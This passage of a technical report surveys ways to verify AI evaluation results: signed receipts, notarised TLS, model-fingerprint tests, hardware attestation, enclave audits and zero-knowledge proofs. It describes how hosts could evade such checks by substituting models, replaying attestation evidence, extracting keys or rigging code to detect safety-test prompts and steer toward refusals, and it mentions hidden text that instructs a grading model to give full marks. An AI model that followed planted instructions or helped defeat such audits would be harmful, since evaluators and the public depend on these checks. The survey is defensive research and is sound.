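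Creating and checking receipts takes little computing time. Figuera ran the software on an Apple M2 laptop, ten times with 1,000 receipts each. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. A signed receipt takes up 467 bytes however long the input and output are, because it contains only their digests. Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of processor time. These timings exclude the time needed to reach a real public log, because the test simulated the log inside the same program. A service could avoid delaying its answer to the agent by submitting the receipt afterwards.

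Sello produces a receipt only when the agent calls a participating service, so an owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted elsewhere. Figuera suggests that certain services could issue regular receipts during a session so that a missing one would be noticeable, but has not built this.

An owner may also miss receipts that do exist. If a log has twenty matching receipts and its operator returns ten, all ten pass every check. The owner could download the whole log, or have services submit each receipt to several logs.

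A service can collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt. It can also sign the same event twice. Figuera's remedy is for owners to treat receipts as duplicates if they have the same service key, token, action type, input digest and output digest, and times within the same second. But if the institute sent twenty copies of p3 at once and got the same stock refusal each time, the receipts could count as one call. The counter in the receipt above would distinguish them.

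The largest obstacle is that services have no reason to sign receipts. Figuera writes that adoption in 2026 is zero and considers three possible incentives: a legal requirement, payment systems that settle only calls with receipts, and customers who pay more for them.

### When the witness belongs to the party under test

Sello works best when the service has no stake in the agent operator's reputation. An airline that sells a ticket to an AI agent has little reason to lie about the sale for the company that runs the agent. In an evaluation, the harness corresponds to the agent and the host of model-A corresponds to the airline. If the host belongs to the developer, the party signing the receipts has a stake in the result.

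The receipt is still a strong safeguard against an institute that invents a call. The institute can't forge the developer's signature, and the developer wouldn't willingly sign for a password-guessing program that its model never wrote. If the institute produces a valid receipt for the program under p3, the developer has in effect admitted that its service sent the program.

A receipt for a refusal is much weaker evidence of how model-A behaves. The developer could recognise the institute's account, send its prompts to a more cautious model and sign receipts that name model-A. The nonce, both digests of the prompt, the digest of the answer and the counter would be correct, and the signature would be valid.

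Collusion is also harder to expose in an evaluation than in Figuera's setting. Figuera points out that a real action often involves several services, so a false receipt may stand out because the other services have none. An evaluation usually has a single target. An evaluator paid by the developer could agree with the developer to sign receipts for a test that neither ran, and there would be no other service's records to check them against.

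A cloud company that hosts another firm's model may care less than that firm about the model's score, but it may still have a financial reason to run a cheaper one. Its receipt is therefore better evidence of what the answer was than of which model produced it.

### Notarised TLS sessions

Receipts require the host's cooperation, and Guan tested AEX only with a simulated provider. By contrast, an evaluator can use notarised TLS sessions even if the service's operators don't know about the method.

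TLS is the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. At the start of a session, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on secret session keys, which they then use to encrypt and authenticate everything they send. As with a shared MAC key, a saved recording of the session would not prove to an outsider what the server sent, because the institute also holds the keys and could have forged the server's response to p3.

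Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, describe a way to obtain proof of where the data in a session came from without the server's permission or any change to it. The method adds a notary on the client's side:

1. The harness and the notary together play the part of the client, and neither has enough of the secret keys to complete the session alone.
2. They encrypt and decrypt the messages by secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without revealing their secret inputs to each other. Only the harness learns the text.
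3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
4. The institute shows readers all or part of the transcript, which they check against the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

Partial disclosure lets the institute hide its account password, but the institute could also use it to mislead readers by hiding an earlier instruction that told the model to comply with everything. Readers should therefore insist on seeing the whole request except the password.

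*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) measures the delay for short messages, with 500 bytes sent and about 1,000 received. Each request in a conversation repeats everything before it, so the paper also measures the delay for the 32nd message.

| Model | Direct call | First notarised message | 32nd notarised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
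| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

Grigor and colleagues say the overhead is typically below a factor of three, but by the 32nd message it was above three for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institute that sends its four prompts separately would see delays closer to those for the first message. Long prompts could be a problem because the public notary in these tests accepted only 4 kilobytes from the client per session.

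A notarised session shows that a server with a particular certificate received p3 and returned a particular answer. If the notary is honest, this is good evidence that the answer wasn't edited and the call wasn't invented. If the institute controlled the notary, it could make up the whole transcript. Dividing the notary's role among several organisations would make this harder.

The certificate identifies only the server at the other end of the connection, not the systems behind it. Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through a company called RedPill, so a notarised transcript of those calls would prove that RedPill's server sent the answers. Readers would still have to trust RedPill that OpenAI's model wrote them. A session with the developer's own server has the same limit, because the encrypted connection ends before the filters, routing and model. If the response includes the name "model-A",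 the transcript proves only that the server sent that name.

The method also does nothing about runs that the institute leaves out. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose which proofs to show, or present an old one as new. They suggest guarding against old proofs by adding timestamps or values from a randomness beacon.

### Detecting another model from its answers

Neither receipts nor notarised sessions rule out history 3. An evaluator who suspects that another model answered can look for signs of it in the answers.

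Resellers appear to swap models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. According to Guan's summary, the study found 17 such services in 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints it tested failed a check of the model's fingerprint, the characteristic pattern of its answers. The paper also compared prices and found that one service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. Fingerprints are indirect evidence and can be wrong.

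Simple comparisons often fail to show which model produced an answer. Cai and colleagues found that compressed models scored almost the same as the originals on benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a compressed Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 33.2%, higher than the original's 29.6%. They also set models to choose the most probable token every time, which should remove chance. Across 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models, because differences in hardware and software can change a token and everything after it.

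The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are more revealing, and Cai and colleagues consider them the best evidence available from software alone. But the provider has to supply them, and in March 2025, four of the eleven providers they surveyed, including Anthropic, supplied none.

Other tests look for a statistical difference across many answers. The quality of such a test depends on its false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags an honest host, and its power, which is how often it flags a host that substitutes.

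Model equality testing compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. It counts how often answers have the same token in the same position, both within each sample and between the two. Cai and colleagues tested it on mixtures of answers from a large Llama model and its compressed version. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, the test detected the mixture only about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance because they had set the false-alarm rate at 5%.

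*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses a host that substitutes another model on only some prompts and tries to detect auditors. The auditor sends prompts that look like ordinary traffic and requests one answer to each. For each prompt, the auditor also generates, say, 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model, scores all the answers, and ranks the service's answer among them. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts.

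*API-TAIL*, a preprint from October 2026 by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate substitution from the legitimate choices of an honest host. The auditor runs the claimed model on each returned answer and measures how improbable each token was. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. For an answer of L tokens, the score is

```
z = sum of (s_t - h_t) / square root of (sum of v_t),   t = 1 ... L
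```

Here s_t is the surprisal of token t, and h_t and v_t are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that point under the claimed model. If the claimed model wrote the answer, z is usually near zero. A much higher z means the answer contains too many tokens the model would rarely choose.

A host that uses an unusual temperature shifts all the scores at once, so the auditor finds the single temperature at which the batch's scores add up to roughly zero and recalculates them at that temperature. Answers from a substitute model should still stand out. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and compares that count with a threshold from simulated honest hosts, which use 16 to 19 different combinations of settings. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold is 5 in 200, so the auditor flags the host if six or more answers score above 3.

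The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary services that the researchers classed as honest. The next table gives the test's power with 200 requests when 10% of the answers came from a substitute. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
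| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Cheaper model from the same family | 89% | 100% |

The second row is the most worrying for an evaluator, because it suggests that a developer could secretly answer with its previous release and might go unnoticed. When the developer's own platform supplied that release, the test missed it in long answers, and its power was only 7% even when the old model wrote a quarter of them.

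Under the same conditions with short answers, the rank test and model equality testing had no power. The researchers used their own adapted versions of both, so this result is weaker evidence against the original methods than it appears. They also built the mixtures themselves, combining real answers from the substitutes with answers they generated locally from the claimed model.

An alarm doesn't always mean substitution. One service in the study openly adds its own system prompt, and *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Those alarms came from a changed prompt (history 2) rather than substitution (history 3).

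These tests measure a service over hundreds of requests and can't show which model produced the answer to p3. If a host substitutes another model at random on 10% of requests, the chance that all four of the institute's answers are genuine is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An audit of 200 further requests might catch the host, but it wouldn't show whether the answer to p3 was substituted. A host could also evade the audit by recognising the auditor and sending it only genuine answers.

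*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it if the developer keeps those weights private. They can instead compare a reseller's answers with reference answers from the developer's own service. But if the developer is suspected of swapping the model, the reference answers come from the same service that is under suspicion.

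## Hardware attestation

A host that signs receipts fills in the model name itself, so a receipt with a false name still has a valid signature. Hardware attestation adds a signer that the host doesn't fully control. A chip in the host's machine signs a statement of which software the machine loaded. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key, and the host isn't supposed to be able to copy it.

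The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change its memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect whole virtual machines this way. Some NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large models run, also have a protected mode.

### The roles in RFC 9334

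*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023, RFC 9334) names the parties to an attestation and doesn't depend on any manufacturer's design.

| Role | Task | In the test of model-A |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, which is a set of claims about its own state | The host's machine |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A service or program that the institute trusts |
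| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The institute |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The developer or an auditor |

One organisation can have several roles. If the institute runs the checking program itself, it is both verifier and relying party. The developer could also run the verifier, but then the party under test would be judging its own evidence.

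### One exchange

When the host starts its server, the machine measures each piece of software before running it. A measurement is a digest of what the machine loaded. In a simplified design, the digests form a chain:

```
m0 = 000...0
m1 = H(m0 || digest of the firmware)
m2 = H(m1 || digest of the operating system)
m3 = H(m2 || digest of the serving program)
m4 = H(m3 || digest of the weights)
```

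Each layer measures the next one, because a program that measured itself could report a false digest. Nothing measures the hardware or unchangeable code at the bottom, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

Before the institute sends p1, it asks for proof of what is running:

1. The verifier sends the host's machine a nonce of 32 random bytes.
2. The chip signs the nonce, the measurement m4 and its own firmware version with its attestation key. The signed statement is the evidence.
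3. The verifier checks the signature, then the certificate for the attestation key. The manufacturer signed that certificate with an intermediate key, which it certified with its root key. The verifier already has a copy of the root public key from a reliable source.
4. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares m4 with the reference values. It also rejects firmware with known flaws.
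5. The verifier signs a result and sends it to the institute.
6. The institute decides whether to go ahead. It might refuse a result that is correct but describes last month's version of model-A.

A correct nonce shows that the chip signed after the verifier sent the request. However, Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in a claim can be much older than the signature on it. For example, the server may have loaded its software weeks earlier.

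The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the institute, which forwards it to a verifier. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence directly to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it can show to many relying parties. This saves work, but the institute then has to check that the result isn't out of date.

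Someone who reads the log a year later can still check the signatures and the measurement, but can't tell whether the nonce was new on the day of the test. The institute could solve this by including a value from a public randomness beacon in the nonce and getting the evidence timestamped.

### From a number to a program

An SEV-SNP measurement is 48 bytes long. It tells the institute nothing until someone connects it to a program whose behaviour people know.

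If the developer simply announces that a measurement belongs to "the model-A server, version 12", a match shows only that the machine loaded whatever the developer gave that name. The program could contain a rule that sends prompts from the institute's account to a more cautious model. Every check would still succeed, because the rule is part of the measured program.

Published source code lets outsiders look for such a rule, but they also need to know that the measured program came from that source. They can check this if the build is reproducible, meaning that it always produces the same bytes from the same source. Anyone can then compile the program, compute its measurement and compare it with the one in the evidence. Ordinary builds often produce different bytes each time because the compiler or another tool writes the date or a folder name into the program.

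A developer may refuse to publish its filter code because people could use it to evade the filters. An auditor could then read the source in private, build the program and sign the resulting reference value. Outside readers would have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer have to rely on the developer alone.

The digest of a model's weights only identifies them, because nobody can read weights as they would read source code. If the developer publishes that digest when it releases model-A, a match shows that the server loaded the released weights and not a compressed copy or the previous release.

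The measurement also has to cover everything that could change the answers. If the measured server reads its system prompt from an ordinary file at startup, the host could add an instruction to that file without changing m4. To prevent this, the server should check the file against a digest in its own measured code, or add the file's digest to the measurement.

### A genuine enclave behind a false endpoint

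Suppose the developer runs the genuine model-A in an enclave in one data centre and a cheaper model on an ordinary server in another. The institute connects to the ordinary server and sends its nonce. That server forwards the nonce to the enclave and returns the enclave's genuine evidence. The signature, nonce and measurement are correct, but the cheaper model answers p3.

Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure association between evidence and the environment it describes, so that nobody can pass off claims from a more trustworthy environment. For an internet service, this means binding the evidence to the key that protects the connection:

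1. The measured program creates a key pair inside the enclave and never releases the private key.
2. It asks the chip to include a digest of the public key in the signed evidence, next to the nonce.
3. The harness opens an encrypted connection and checks that the server at the other end has the matching private key.

The ordinary server can still forward the evidence, but it can't complete a connection under the enclave's key. If it passes the whole encrypted connection on to the enclave, the genuine model A responds, and the ordinary server can't read or change the messages.

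The connection has to end inside the enclave. If the gateway decrypts the request and forwards it, the institute has bound its connection only to the gateway and has no guarantee about what happens to p3 after that. The filters and the router should therefore also run inside the enclave, or in enclaves of their own.

Researchers who formally analysed attestation protocols, including Intel's method for combining attestation with TLS, have repeatedly found flaws in the binding that let attackers replay evidence or divert it to another party.

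### Processors and GPUs together

The program that serves a large model runs on a processor from AMD or Intel, while GPUs do most of the model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that pairs the processor's TEE with a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. The model stays encrypted until a service outside the machine checks the attestation and releases the decryption key.

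Each chip produces its own evidence with its own key. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several attesting parts a composite device, such as a large network router with several slots. Each slot attests to its own state, and a main slot collects the evidence from the others, adds a description of the whole device and sends everything to the verifier. In an AI server, the software in the processor's TEE can collect the evidence. It can also appraise the GPU's evidence and report only the outcome, but then the verifier has to trust that the measured software did the appraisal properly.

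The relay problem also arises inside the machine, because the host could present evidence from a genuine protected GPU while sending the model's data to another device. The software in the processor's TEE should therefore set up an encrypted link to the GPU that supplied the evidence and use only that GPU.

GPU evidence describes the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration. It doesn't identify the model, since the GPU processes whatever weights the serving program sends it. The institute needs the processor's evidence to identify the serving program and weights, and the GPU's evidence to identify where the program sent them. If eight GPUs share the work, it needs evidence for all eight. It also has to trust two manufacturers, because anyone who stole either one's signing keys could fake evidence about part of the machine.

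### After the software has loaded

A measurement describes what the machine loaded. It doesn't show that the program is correct, and it doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running program. NVIDIA lists vulnerabilities in the application among the risks its design doesn't cover.

The *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* (2026), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, separates evidence about the platform, the program as stored and the program as it runs. Practice is much further along with the first two. The framework calls attestation at launch foundational but says continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined". *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) addresses this gap with AEGIS, a system that attests whether an AI agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it was authorised to do.

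Prompts and answers arrive after launch, so the attestation covers them only if the measured program records them. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, tried this with a record of an AI agent's action, using a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and measurements. Software can change a TPM's measurement registers only by extending them, which means replacing the old value with a digest of that value and a new measurement, as in a hash chain.

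Sokolov extended one register with a digest of the action's outcome and had the TPM sign its registers. The verifier accepted this evidence but rejected the evidence from a second run, in which Sokolov had extended the register with a digest of a different outcome.

The verifier could do this only because its reference value already included the right outcome. Nobody knows beforehand how model-A will answer p3, so in an evaluation the enclave would instead have to add a digest of each answer to a register, and readers would later recompute the register's value from the published log. They would also have to trust the software that extends the register. Dishonest software could add the digest of a refusal while sending the institute a program, and the chip would still sign the register's value.

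### The missing nonce check in Veraison

The same experiment uncovered a flaw in Project Veraison, open-source software that implements the verifier's role with a separate module, or scheme, for each type of evidence. Sokolov found that the scheme for one kind of TPM evidence checked the signature and register values but never compared the nonce in the evidence with the one Veraison had sent.

Someone who had captured one good piece of evidence could submit it again later, and Veraison would still accept it. A host could record evidence while its server was in the approved state, then load other software and keep presenting the old evidence. The flaw was easy to overlook because Veraison copied the nonce it had sent into its signed result, so a reader who saw the right nonce there might reasonably assume that Veraison had found it in the evidence.

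Sokolov then read the source code of four more schemes. Another TPM scheme also lacked the check, but the three schemes for other platforms, including AMD's SEV-SNP, had it. The fix adds one line of code that extracts the nonce from the evidence and a short policy rule that compares it with the current session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison accepted a piece of evidence in its own session and rejected the same bytes in a later one.

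Sokolov ran one of the two faulty schemes and only read the code of the other. The TPM was emulated in software, so the experiment didn't test the strength of real chips. Sokolov argues that the emulation doesn't affect the finding, and that seems right, because the error is in how the verifier treats the evidence, whatever produced it. Sokolov describes the flaw as a missing check in a reference scheme, not in a production service.

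Sokolov reported the problem to Veraison's maintainers on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a change that extracts the nonce and tests for replays, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the policy rule, so anyone who uses the scheme should make sure their own policy compares the nonces.

### When the key leaves the chip

All of these checks assume that only the genuine chip can use its attestation key. Researchers broke that assumption in 2025 with an attack called TEE.fail. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully patched machines with AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine.

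Anyone who physically extracts an attestation key from a processor can forge attestations. A server running a cheaper model could then present model-A's measurement with a valid signature and certificate chain. AMD and Intel both treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope for their attestation hardware.

That position suits a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly worries about hackers or a rogue administrator. It is less suited to an evaluation, where the host that readers may suspect of swapping models also owns the machines and can open them.

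If the verifier accepts any genuine chip from the manufacturer, the attacker doesn't need access to the machine that serves model-A. They can use a key taken from another machine to sign attestations for a server anywhere, until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes that chip's certificate. Birkholz and colleagues describe a narrower policy, in which the verifier accepts only particular devices. The institute could insist on a short list of machines in a data centre that neither it nor the developer controls.

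Everyone still has to trust the manufacturer, since it could certify a false attestation key itself. The Agentic AI Foundation writes that verifiable evidence narrows the set of parties a reader has to trust but "does not reduce that set to nobody".

### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for recording what AI agents did and under which rules. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation announced on 25 August 2026 that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE and that the foundation would oversee it.

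TRACE mostly combines existing standards. It takes its roles from RFC 9334, uses a standard token format for the record, and relies on SCITT for registration in a public log. Other formats cover the verifier's verdict, the agent's identity and the software's origin. *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on PyPI (the main index of Python packages), contains an example record for an agent that processes payments. The values in that record have different kinds of support.

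| Field | Content | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Type of TEE and measurement | The chip's signature |
| Confirmation key | Public key for checking the record | The chip's signature, if the evidence covers the key |
| Policy | Digest of the rules and whether the software enforced them | The measured software |
| Tool transcript | Digest of the tool calls and their number | The measured software |
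| Model | Provider, name, version and digest of the weights | The measured software, if it loaded the weights itself |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Whoever assigned the label |
| Build provenance | Where the software came from | The build service |
| Appraisal | The verdict on the evidence | The verifier |
| Transparency | Address of an entry in a registry | The registry's operator |

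The hardware directly supports only the first two rows. For the policy and the tool transcript, readers have to trust the measured software, which they can do if they know its source. The model field in the example names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a digest of its weights. Anthropic doesn't publish those weights, so a company whose agent uses Claude over the internet can't compute the digest and would have to copy it from somewhere.

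The time in the record is no better supported than the time in the institute's log. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no internal clock and can't trust an external one. In the TRACE example, the time of issue works out to 23 June 2025, but the registry address contains the date 23 June 2026. The mismatch is only an error in an illustration, but a real record with the same error could have a valid signature.

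The project also provides software that creates such records. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes a gateway that runs inside a TEE and receives agents' tool calls. It checks each call against the policy, then allows, denies or redacts it and adds the decision to a hash chain. At the end of the session, it signs a record of the tools, the decisions and the chain. According to PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the signing key never leaves the TEE, and changing any policy file changes the digest in the record. But a tool call that doesn't pass through the gateway isn't recorded in the chain.

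A TRACE record can show which calls reached a measured gateway and what the gateway decided. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that such evidence doesn't prove that the policy was the right one. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, went too far when he said, in a statement reported by Infosecurity Magazine, that general adoption of TRACE would make it possible to "prove what [AI agents] actually did".

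For the institute's four prompts, a TRACE record would add little beyond the measurement. The example record has no field for prompts or answers, and model-A called no tools, so the number of calls would be zero whether it wrote the program under p3 or refused. The format may still change, since the project labels version 0.1 a developer preview and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) already cites a version 0.2.

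### Attestation and the five histories

Suppose the developer runs its gateway, filters, router and model-A inside an attested enclave, and an auditor has read the code and confirmed that it does not alter prompts. Suppose also that the measurement covers the weights and the system prompt, the harness connects under the enclave's key, and nobody has extracted a key from the hardware.

These checks reassure the institute while the test is running, but not someone who later reads its log. As in any encrypted session, both ends hold the session keys, so the institute could have made up the transcript. A later reader needs receipts that contain the fields of a target-side attestation and are signed by the measured program with a key that exists only inside the enclave.

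| What lies behind the entry for p3 | The institute checks the attestation, no receipts | A reader checks receipts signed inside the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone edited the answer afterwards | Not detected | Detected from the digest of the answer |
| 2. The prompt changed on its way to the model | The institute can rule out a change at the host | Detected from the digests of the request and the model's input |
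| 3. Another model answered | The institute can rule it out | Detected from the digest of the weights |
| 4. The publisher left other runs out | Not detected | Detected only if the counter shows a gap |
| 5. The call never took place | Not detected | Detected, because the invented row has no receipt |

Attestation adds most in histories 2 and 3. Without it, the host could sign a receipt with false digests of the model's input and weights. Attestation shows that the measured program computed both digests, and the host can't make that program report false ones without changing the measurement.

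History 4 remains hard to rule out even with a counter inside the enclave. NVIDIA points out that the machines' operator can always stop a protected workload. If the program keeps its counter only in memory, the counter resets to 1 after a restart. An institute working with the host could make nineteen attempts at p3, have the server restarted, and then run the four prompts it wanted to publish, whose receipts would be numbered 1 to 4.

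A developer could run the attested server only for evaluators and give everyone else a cheaper model. Customers can find this out by requesting evidence from the server they are connected to, checking that the evidence is bound to their connection, and comparing its measurement with the one in the institute's log.

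## Evaluations run in attested hardware, proved or re-executed

Attesting the server covers the host's side of an evaluation, but the harness still runs on the institute's own machine. If the harness runs inside the enclave too, the chip can sign a record of the whole test, and neither party can change the answer to p3 before the chip signs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this kind and measures a prototype. The design also keeps model-A's weights hidden from the institute and the prompts hidden from the developer, since a model trained on the prompts would score too well.

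### An audit inside an enclave

Suppose a regulator has agreed to the institute's test code and its four prompts. The test then runs as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a key pair. The chip signs the image's measurement together with the public key.
2. The developer and the institute each check this evidence against the image they expect.
3. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and uploads them. The institute does the same with its test code and prompts.
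4. The enclave runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither can tamper with the enclave's other software.
5. The test code reduces the answers to a single result, such as the share of refusals.
6. The chip signs a statement that binds the result to the digests of everything that went into it, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

In simplified form, the statement is

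```
Sign( image measurement || H(weights) || H(test code) || H(prompts) || result )
```

If the hardware is sound, nobody can edit the result afterwards, invent the test or swap the weights without changing a digest, and only the test code can change the prompts on their way to the model.

Outside readers learn little from the digest of secret test code. Code that ignored the model and always printed a perfect score would get an equally valid statement, so readers have to rely on the regulator, which saw the code beforehand.

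A single result also wouldn't settle the dispute over p3, because "one refusal in four" doesn't show which prompt the model refused. The test code could add a Merkle root of the four entries to its result. The institute could then later disclose p3 and its answer while keeping the other prompts private.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) instead proposes a signed record for every item, in this case each grant proposal that a funding agency's model scores. Each record contains the digest of the applicant's file, the digest of the text the model read, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time and the scores. The record needs both digests because the agency first removes hidden text, which might instruct the model to give full marks.

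The stripping takes place outside the enclave, so the attestation doesn't show that the agency left the visible text unchanged. To check this, an auditor would have to repeat the conversion on the original file and compare digests. Bicakci also says that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

### Speed and cost of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's type of TEE. To save memory, they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They repeated the test on ordinary processors without an enclave and on a GPU.

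| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Dollars per 100,000 tokens | 5.80 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 0.12 |
| Correct on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, a 500-token program in answer to p3 would take four and a half minutes in the enclave and two and a half seconds on the GPU.

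According to the paper's cost table, running the prototype in an enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU to the four-core machine without an enclave ($0.12 against $2.61). Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model on ordinary processors, since the enclave roughly doubles the price.

The GPU ran the model uncompressed and with a different context size, so the 7.5-point gap on MMLU doesn't measure the effect of the enclave. The three processor set-ups used the same compressed weights, and their scores differ by up to four points. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could explain those differences.

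Enclaves with GPUs should add much less overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times, while the technical report on a later pilot cites earlier work on NVIDIA's H100 that reported less than 5%.

Amazon both makes the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud, so anyone who relies on the prototype's signature has to trust that one company. The developer and the institute could repeat the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves and let readers choose which signature to believe. But each enclave would receive the weights and the prompts, and a flaw in any enclave could leak both.

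### Two pilots with GPU enclaves

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a GPU enclave with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side used real secrets in the trial. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's unpublished models, and five rows of the CAMEL-bio dataset for the institute's confidential tests. Both went into an H100 enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

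A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the data. Staff on both sides then reviewed and signed the code. With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 71 seconds of computer time to move the files, run the test and return the results. Only the researcher who started the run received the results, so outsiders had nothing to check.

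In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test with real secrets on both sides. The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on an H100 in Google's own cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the parties and what they protected. AVERI is a research institute for AI evaluation, and MLCommons publishes benchmarks.

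| Party | What it contributed | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights and the code that runs it | The prompts and the answers |
| AVERI | A test with unpublished prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark | The weights |
| Singapore AISI | A test with its own unpublished prompts, on harmful content in Singapore's context | The weights |

The evaluators had good reason to hide their prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

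The chip attested the software in the enclave, from the firmware up to OpenMined's program PySyft. All of it except the chip makers' lowest layers is built reproducibly from public source code. Each party checks the evidence for itself and uploads its files only if every measurement matches. The party that starts the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other special power.

Both sides may also have trade secrets in their code, so the design lets them redact parts of it. Software then confirms that the redacted parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This keeps the prompts secret, but it doesn't show that the redacted code treats test prompts like any others. The code could use only permitted mathematical functions and still recognise prompts that look like a safety test, then steer the model towards a refusal. The developer could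 write such code without seeing the institute's prompts, because it knows roughly what safety tests look like.

Trask and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave's guarantees would require collusion between the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer. In this pilot, Google owned both the cloud provider and the model. The TEE.fail attack needed physical access to a machine, which Google has, but no help from the manufacturer. Nothing suggests that Google tried such an attack.

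The announcements by Isaac and colleagues and by OpenMined contain no scores or signed evidence, and both refer readers to *Double Blind Evals* for the details. To check the test without relying on its participants, an outsider would need the signed evidence, the digests of the weights and prompts, and the result. Schnabl's design puts these in a public log.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

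With an enclave, readers trust a chip instead of the host. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust either about the calculation. The developer first publishes a commitment c to model-A's weights. For p3, it then computes a proof of the statement

```
I know weights w and a nonce n such that
Commit(w, n) = c   and   Model(w, p3) = answer
```

Anyone can check the proof using c, the prompt and the answer, and they learn nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. The developer can't feasibly make a valid proof of a false statement. In most systems, "Model" has to be public, including the number and size of the layers.

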